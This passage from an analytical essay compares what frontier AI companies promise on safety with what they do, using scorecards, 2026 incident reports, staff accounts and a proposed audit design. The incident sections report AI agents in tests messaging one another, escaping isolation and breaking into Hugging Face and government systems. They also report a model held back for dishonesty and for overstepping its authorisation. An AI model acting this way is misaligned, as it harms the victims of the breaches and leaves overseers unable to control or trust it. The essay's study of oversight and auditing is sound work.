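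Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The three indicators were whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

| Company | What it does | What it publishes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Protects its weights in all three ways | A description of all three | 3 of 3 |
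| B | Protects its weights in all three ways | Nothing | 0 of 3 |
| C | Does not protect its weights | Nothing | 0 of 3 |
| D | Does not protect its weights | A description of protections it lacks | 3 of 3 |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing any evidence, and that full disclosure could weaken security. But they argue that companies could probably disclose more, because at least one company met each indicator. That is reasonable, but a score of zero is still not evidence of poor security. For example, Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to others, but it received no point because it did not show that it uses such a programme for its own AI systems.

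The figures for weight security also depend on how one counts Palantir, a data-analysis company. The 17% average counts it as zero. The detailed tables give it full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Companies also received default points for marking AI-generated audio and images if their models produced neither, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points.

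The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself could earn a company two points, or about 7 percentage points, but those points explain only a small part of the gap. The members may be more careful or may just publish more.

The scoring works best for the promise to report publicly, because a company that publishes nothing has not kept it. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may have had nothing to report, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than those that already existed.

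### Points for wording

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They first published the scores in December 2025 and have since revised them. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. However, a company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, so the high standard is not the only reason for much of the shortfall.

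The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. They disclose this connection and publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score so that others can check the scores.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on the criterion for what their frameworks contain about risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs, and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security. xAI also scored 50%, partly for a statement that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

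On another criterion, speaking up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90% because they promised that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously. Anthropic also promised a policy to protect them from retaliation, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and most of the others scored 10% or less.

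In Schein's terms, these commitments are all espoused values. A score of 90% means that a company promised a good reporting channel, but it doesn't show whether anyone has used the channel or what happened to those who did.

A low score can also mislead. OpenAI scored 25% for speaking up because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no promise against retaliation. OpenAI has published the policy separately, but Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. They accept that their method may underrate companies with good practices and sparse documents, and overrate companies that write detailed commitments but do not follow them.

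### Grades from a panel

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their evidence covered 37 indicators and was collected up to 3 June 2026. It included the companies' own publications, press reports, test results and a survey of the companies, so the index depends less on promises than the other two assessments do. But the institute says that it cannot verify individual company claims and that the index's focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

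Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C+ means that the reviewers agreed or that their grades ranged from B+ to D+.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
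|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Not scored | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba | Not scored | No framework | D- |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | No framework | F |

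Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three assessments. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three rely heavily on what companies publish, and these two publish a lot. The scores also depend on the standard each assessment uses, so OpenAI's 83% and 33% do not show that it keeps its promises to the White House better than it manages risk.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also reflect its agenda: whether the company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either. The grades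 may still be right, but a panel with other views might have graded the same evidence differently.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It said that its business customers decide how to deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, because a company has less control over a model once others can run it. But it does not explain why Mistral lacks the framework it promised in Seoul.

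Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous one.

Part of the survey concerned whistleblowing. One company replied that confidentiality clauses in its staff agreements could restrict some public disclosures, though not reports inside the company or to regulators. Another said its agreements contained no such restrictions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers thought several companies' records were worse than their policies. For example, they gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

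The survey also asked about internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model, often before the public gets it. At this stage, a model that is good at hacking might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI answered that outside testers finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. It added that it monitors its internal coding agents automatically and is working on stronger safeguards.

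The Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order of these events, but its survey appendix shows that another company answered that the tests came first. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use. Companies that left the question blank received no such advice, just as a hospital unit that reports few errors may not be asked about them.

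### Promises that outsiders can check

Some promises leave a dated public record, so outsiders can check whether a company kept them without taking its word for it. The simplest is the promise to publish a framework. Twelve companies have done so, but Stelling and colleagues list six that signed in Seoul and had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Their list omits IBM and Samsung Electronics, which also signed and are not among the 12. Z.ai confirmed in the 2026 survey that it had no official framework yet, more than a year after the deadline. xAI released a draft of its framework in February 2025 and a final version in August.

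An outsider can also check whether a company publishes a safety report with a new model. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. xAI might argue that the framework was still a draft, but it had told the public what to expect and then didn't do it.

A report can also describe a slightly different model from the one the public gets. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations, and that its model card summary did not mention them. It said its full reports give more detail, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship model under its framework. The changes may well have been harmless, but outsiders could not have learned of them from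 the summary.

Promises to test a model before launch are harder to check, because outsiders see the launch but not the test. Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to involve independent experts in red-teaming for major public releases. OpenAI appears to have kept this promise for GPT-5.5. It says it gave early versions and final candidates to outside assessors, and that the model's testers included the US and British governments' AI institutes and several private organisations. It also published some of their findings. The promise covers public releases, so OpenAI did not break it by using a model internally before the outside tests were finished.

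The testers could contradict OpenAI if this account were false, which makes it more credible than an unsupported claim. But they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its own report. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did publish findings from before an earlier release, and said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. None of the 12 companies promises in its framework to let outside evaluators report without interference.

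California's SB 53 gives companies a legal reason to keep some of these promises. It requires large frontier companies to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also encourage vague promises, because a company that carries on with development is much easier to fine if it wrote "we will pause development" than if it wrote "we may consider pausing". Many of the frameworks already contain vague wording of this kind.

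### Changed promises and broken ones

In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if necessary. It dropped the promise to pause unilaterally in the third version, released in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

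Anthropic changed its commitment here, which is different from breaking it. A company breaks a commitment when it acts against the version in force at the time. To show that Anthropic did this, a critic would need to identify a model that it trained or released while the old policy required a pause. One of the institute's reviewers made a serious criticism of the change itself, writing that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

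The old promise was also less firm than it sounded, because the previous policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed equally dangerous models without them. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic published a long explanation of the new policy, so outsiders can at least dispute its reasons.

Other companies have explained less. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced the names of three bodies that oversee safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the companies' safety practices, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability when xAI released it in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, omitted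 these thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that without stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards.

A company might never break a promise if it revises its framework whenever one becomes inconvenient. As with the normalisation of deviance, outsiders can see the shift only by comparing the current framework with dated earlier versions.

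The effect of Anthropic's change on practised safety depends on whether the company would have paused under the old policy. If so, it has removed a real constraint. If not, its statement is now closer to its practice, but its models are no safer than before.

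## AI companies: incidents, costly decisions and staff accounts

A written promise to pause does not show whether a company would stop work when stopping is expensive. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work after AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own for a long time. To judge practised safety, we need to know what the people in charge of these agents knew, what they decided and whom they told.

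### Early signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, but some of its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

In late May an OpenAI team noticed that agents meant to be isolated were messaging one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call traced the alert to the agents' messages and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and began repairs. The tests resumed around 8 July, once the repairs were finished. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says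 that the agents' message board was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident.

So at least two groups of staff had seen the messages before the leaders made their decision, but the information had not reached the leaders. This looks more like the military command in Sagan's study, whose people did not reliably pass on bad news, than like the two sets of books at Upper Big Branch. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. The simplest explanation is that the people who contacted Hugging Face did not know who was responsible.

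The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse as a failure of communication, because the staff on call knew about the messages and chose to continue. They apparently had the authority to stop the test, but it is not clear whether they could raise a false alarm without punishment, as the sailors on the aircraft carriers could. The alert may also have looked less alarming at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI concedes in its technical report, quoted by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

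OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, to investigate. They talked to staff, read the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and published a 91-page report in August. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. However, as Forlini reports, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May, the decision in June and the first response to the outage on 5 July fall outside those dates.

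The independent investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but most of what outsiders know about the staff comes from OpenAI. The company's account is fairly credible where it is embarrassing, since a company has little reason to invent a missed warning, though OpenAI could still have left out something worse.

### When outsiders were told

Four companies have acknowledged incidents in which their AI systems got out of a test environment or behaved in a similar way. The table shows what is known about when each company found out and when it told anyone.

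| Company and incident | Date of incident | Company learned | Company disclosed | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with signs from May | 20 July | To Hugging Face on 20 July, to the public on 21 July | An internal alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | To the government on 10 September | OpenAI's review of past incidents |
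| Anthropic: misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown, but it followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta: internal testing | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 August | Unknown, but it followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google | May | Unknown | Confirmed in September | A press report |

The time before disclosure has two parts:

time to disclosure = time to find out + time to tell

Taking a long time to discover an incident suggests poor monitoring, while taking a long time to disclose it after that raises a question about candour. The second column of dates has gaps for Anthropic, Meta and Google, so we can't tell whether slow discovery or slow disclosure explains the delay. For example, Anthropic disclosed its incidents at least three months after the first one, but it might have learned of them in April or the day before it disclosed them.

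The Medicare case is the only one with a delay long enough to be worth splitting into the time OpenAI took to find out and the time it took to tell the government, and with enough dates to do so. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a portal and read statistics that were not public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. Of the 84 days in between, OpenAI took 44 to 74 to find out and the remaining 10 to 40 to tell the government, depending on the day in August when it learned. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

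Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He gave two reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says staff used an ordinary inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Both reasons are believable, and neither implies that anyone wanted to hide the breach, but they show that telling the victim quickly was not yet a settled rule.

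OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was likely to look for the culprit. Australia did not know anything had happened, and OpenAI took at least ten days to tell it. We would expect this pattern if the company acted faster when others could find out. But there are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger, and by August OpenAI's staff were sorting through many possible incidents at once.

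OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the breach, because the chance of detection in the compliance model was close to zero. Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered it without the email. When another OpenAI agent breached a New South Wales government system, the company told the state within 48 hours. That is an improvement, but Australian politicians were by then watching OpenAI closely, so it does not show what the company would do if a government were paying less attention.

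We know far less about the other companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta reported similar behaviour in internal tests. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* attributes their disclosures to OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. Google confirmed its incident only after journalists had reported it. This is the least reassuring of the prompts for disclosure in the table, but we don't know when Google learned of the incident, so we can't say that it held anything back.

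Ranking the companies by the number of incidents they have admitted would be a mistake, because a company that looked less hard would have fewer to report. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites, which is a substantial search but one Anthropic carried out itself.

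### Pauses and a withheld model

A safety decision is better evidence of practised safety when the company loses something by making it. Several decisions AI companies made in 2026 deserve to be taken seriously by that standard.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let the work resume case by case. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reported great cost and delays to its research. An August article in Fortune (2026) reports that the new controls would add about 20% to the computing needed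 for parts of training, and quotes outside estimates that the computing for the investigation had cost between $4 million and $15 million. The later review of past incidents costs about $500,000 a day, which adds up to the same range in 8 to 30 days.

Anthropic also announced a pause in a post of 31 August, "Improving our alignment and security efforts". It said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, so by then it was no longer bound by that pledge.

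In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company halted training of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while Press Trust of India gave 20 September. OpenAI had announced the wider pause by 25 September, so it took at most five days to react if the later date is right, and at most 23 days if the earlier one is.

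A few days later OpenAI called off the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Between the two events, OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers and trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

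One possible reading is that safety overrode the schedule. The withheld model is the best evidence for this, because the test results were OpenAI's own. The company has the final say on what its reports contain, so it could have released the model with a reassuring one. A tester or an employee might have contradicted the report, but the managers at Upper Big Branch took a similar risk. OpenAI instead gave up two months of sales of an improved flagship model, or at least two months of whatever the improvement would have earned.

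The other reading is that OpenAI and Anthropic were under close scrutiny, like a hospital in inspection week. Other companies' executives had been demanding details of the Hugging Face attack since July, according to another Fortune (2026) article. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post had over 100 million views within days and brought together three senators who usually disagree about AI, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). By then, the chief executives of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Another incident that month would have been extremely damaging for OpenAI, so a company that cared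 only about its reputation might have made the same decisions.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. These are safety problems, but they also make a model less useful to a business that wants to delegate work to it.

Decisions made before the public was paying attention could help separate the readings. In June and early July OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, and in August and September its leaders paused training. That seems to count against the first reading, but the people who decided in June were also more junior and knew much less about what the agents could do. What the company learned about the agents may have been enough to change its decisions, even without public attention.

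Later events are more informative, though still ambiguous. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks an outsider might have thought the pause was still on. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October, a month after training had restarted, that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked the company to keep its pause until independent oversight existed.

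Some of the changes are meant to last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If OpenAI keeps these measures in place after the public has lost interest, that will be better evidence of its priorities than the pauses were.

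The same post is vaguer about who makes the decisions. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal safety group and overseen by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This does not specify which decisions those bodies must see, or whether either has ever overruled a product team.

### What staff have said in public

Complaints from staff inside the companies predate the incidents. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that the company's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the month before, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on risks. OpenAI did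 not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Leike's complaint is about practised safety, but it was made two years before the incidents, so it is better treated as history than as evidence about OpenAI in 2026.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and told colleagues that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not give a specific reason for leaving. His remark comes close to defining the difference between espoused and enacted values, but an outsider can't check it without an example. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over a different subject, the company's plans for advertising.

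Coxon resigned in September more over the whole industry's course than over any particular breach of Anthropic's rules. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view. Their endorsements are modest evidence that people there feel able to voice alarm about AI in general. They don't show whether anyone would feel able to accuse their own managers of a particular failure, which is harder.

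In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The letter shows that concern extended beyond a few people who had left. But it is about what the industry should do, and a person could sign it while believing that their own employer follows its safety rules carefully. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

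David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned around the start of October. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed. He blamed a culture of optimism in which people expect to solve problems as they arise. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 releases and helped to draft OpenAI's safety framework, and that he wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports.

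Robinson's testimony carries more weight than most because he knew both what the company published and how it prepared those publications. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted an audience but doesn't make his account wrong. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can rush some launches and hold back others.

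### The dispute over three dismissals

Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. The fullest account is KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

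Balesni and Korbak say the company told them the reason was how they had communicated with outside safety organisations. Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing, and Balesni denies having shared any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. All three consider the stated reasons a pretext.

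OpenAI denies this. It says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and the breaches went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. It also released a memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations on safety. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide who is right. Reading an executive's email can be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, but a company could also use it as a pretext to get rid of a critic. It would help to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside safety research. If it usually gave them a warning, the researchers' suspicion would look much more plausible.

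The dismissals could affect safety climate whether or not they were justified. The three researchers say the remaining staff have become more cautious, which is plausible, though the researchers have an interest in saying so. An employee who hears that two people lost their jobs over contact with METR, and never sees the evidence against them, may well decide to tell METR less. Outside evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, so even a justified dismissal can hinder later investigations if the company handles it badly.

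### Who speaks and who stays silent

Most of these accounts come from people who had already left, and nearly all come from researchers or people who worked on safety. They probably know a lot about testing and care about it more than most of their colleagues. The people whose decisions mattered most in the summer of 2026 were the staff who received the alert on 27 June and the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. None of them has given a public account in these reports.

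Speaking out can be very expensive. The forum post *OpenAI exodus* states that Kokotajlo gave up shares worth 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement. Few people can afford that, and someone with a milder complaint or less money would probably sign and say nothing. Satisfied employees also have little reason to write essays, and readers might assume that those who did were protecting their shares.

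The number of public critics is a poor guide to how many staff are worried. Suppose two companies each have 4,000 employees. At the first, 10% think that safety comes second to product launches, and 2% of those people say so publicly. At the second, 30% think so, but only 0.5% of those people say so publicly, because the company treats critics more harshly. The first company will have eight public critics and the second six, although three times as many staff are worried at the second.

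Second-hand reports have the same problem, and the person relaying them can introduce further errors. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi draws on conversations with staff. He thinks Anthropic has a stronger safety culture than its rivals, but that much of the company does not share it. He thinks OpenAI's problems are deeper. He may be right, and his account suggests that Anthropic has several subcultures, which fits what researchers have found in older industries. But the people who talk to a blogger about AI risk are not a random sample of either company's employees.

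Outsiders lack the view of ordinary staff who have neither resigned nor signed anything. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey doesn't provide it, because companies answered the questions, not their employees. An independent, anonymous survey of staff would come closer. On-call engineers as well as safety researchers could say whether anyone would thank them for stopping a test.

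## How the difference could be tested in AI companies

A hospital can measure its observation gap within months because its staff have thousands of occasions to clean their hands. Frontier AI companies also have safety rules that staff follow or skip many times a month, and their computers record much of what happens. An outside assessor with access to those records could compare how often staff follow the rules when they expect a check and when they don't. No frontier AI company seems to have published such a comparison.

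### From a promise to a count

The assessor needs a commitment that comes down to a specific act, and a complete list of the occasions that called for it. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, which is specific enough to use. The measure could be

compliance = internal deployments with a completed review beforehand ÷ all internal deployments that needed one

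Giving new powers, such as internet access, to a model already in internal use would also count as a deployment.

A company can easily manipulate the denominator of the fraction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally. If a company decides case by case whether a rule applies, it can reach 100% by excluding every deployment that skipped the review. The assessor should therefore take the list of deployments from the systems that run the models, rather than from the review team's files, and ask the company to justify each exclusion.

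Records that people create in the course of their work are better evidence than forms they fill in for an assessor. The computer that starts a model records the time, as does the software reviewers use to sign off. To discourage later editing, the company could send the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from its contents. The code reveals nothing about the log, but it will no longer match if somebody changes an entry. It would not detect entries that were false or missing from the start.

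The table applies the same approach to six commitments. The time limits are only examples.

| Commitment | What to count | Record | Likely way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a model before using it internally | Share of deployments with a completed review beforehand | Deployment log and time of sign-off | Call the deployment an experiment, or sign without reading |
| Keep models in training off the live internet | Share of training runs with no outside connection | Network traffic log | Route the connection through a system the rule doesn't cover |
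| Investigate alerts about agents' behaviour | Share of serious alerts that a person examines within 24 hours | Alert system | Redefine "serious", or close alerts unread |
| Test the version that the public gets | Share of releases identical to the version tested | Fingerprints of the tested and released models | Describe later changes as too minor to count |
| Pass on staff concerns promptly | Share of concerns that reach the responsible team within five working days | Case files | Handle concerns by word of mouth, so that nobody opens a case |
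| Tell outsiders affected by an incident | Days from the first internal sign to the notification | Incident tickets and sent messages | Start the clock when the investigation ends |

Publishing the number of cases as well as the percentages would expose some of these tricks. If serious alerts fall from 200 a month to 20 just after the study begins, somebody has probably changed the definition. Signing without reading is harder to detect. Experts who don't know which team wrote each review could grade a random sample and check whether the reviewer had considered the powers the model actually received.

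### Drawing lots for teams and weeks

Before the study starts, the company tells all staff that an outside assessor will check the records of some weeks. It also promises not to discipline anyone over what the assessor finds, as airlines do for their cockpit audits. The assessor then draws lots to decide how to treat each team in each week:

- In an announced week, the team learns the Friday before that the assessor will examine its deployments.
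- In a reminder week, the team receives a message that restates the rule but does not mention a check.
- In an ordinary week, the team hears nothing.

The assessor then examines the records from all three kinds of week in the same way, and the people who score them do not know which kind of week each record comes from. The observation gap is compliance in announced weeks minus compliance in ordinary weeks. The reminder weeks help explain the gap. If compliance is as high in reminder weeks as in announced ones, staff had mostly forgotten the rule. If it is as low as in ordinary weeks, staff are probably responding to the prospect of a check.

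Checking the records afterwards is better than a surprise visit for this purpose, because staff know they are being observed as soon as a visitor arrives. Visits are still useful for things that leave no record, such as whether an engineer on night duty knows how to stop a test.

A team might postpone a rushed deployment until its announced week is over. The assessor should therefore count each deployment in the week the team had planned for it before the announcement, even if it happens later.

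Staff will know that the assessor might check any week, so they may be more careful than usual even in ordinary weeks. That would make the measured gap too small. Records from the months before anyone had heard of the study can give a rough estimate of this error, although other things may have changed since then.

The assessor should also publish the analysis plan before drawing lots. The plan should define a lapse, specify which deployments count, name the main comparison and set a publication date. It should count missing records as lapses, or teams will have a reason to lose them. Without a plan, someone could look at all six commitments and report whichever result they liked. Even with no real gap on any of them, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about 26%.

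Finally, the company has to agree in advance that the assessor will publish the result, whatever it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies should be able to correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions, and that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. Both rules would suit this study.

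### How many cases the study needs

Suppose compliance is 78% in announced weeks and 55% in ordinary weeks, which are the open and covert rates from the Kaohsiung hospital. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a gap that does not exist (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). By those standards,

cases per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

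where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 62 cases per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives 65. Smaller gaps need many more cases, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

Deployments by the same team also tend to resemble one another, since a careful team is careful most of the time. Ten deployments by one team therefore tell us less than ten by different teams. The correction is

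multiplier = 1 + (cases per team − 1) × intra-team correlation

The intra-team correlation is 0 if deployments by the same team are no more alike than deployments by different teams, and 1 if all of a team's deployments have the same result. With ten deployments per team and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9.

| Rates to tell apart | Cases per group | After multiplying by 1.9 | Teams per group |
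|---|---|---|---|
| 78% and 55% | 65 | 124 | 13 |
| 78% and 65% | 190 | 360 | 36 |
| 78% and 73% | 1,160 | 2,200 | 220 |

A large company could run the study in the first row within a few months, with 39 teams for the three kinds of week. Few companies could run the study in the last row. A study with 39 teams would not detect a gap of five points, so a result of "no significant gap" would not show that there was none.

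The multiplier applies if each team stays in one group throughout the study. If every team has some weeks of each kind, its general carefulness affects all the groups equally and the study needs fewer cases. Planning for the larger number is still prudent, because a team may stay careful for a while after an announced week.

If an assessor checks 60 randomly chosen deployments and finds no lapses, the true rate of lapses could still be about 5%, because a company with that rate would pass such a check about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 checks without a lapse. This uncertainty would not arise if the company had only 60 deployments and the assessor checked them all.

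### Surveys, test reports and delays

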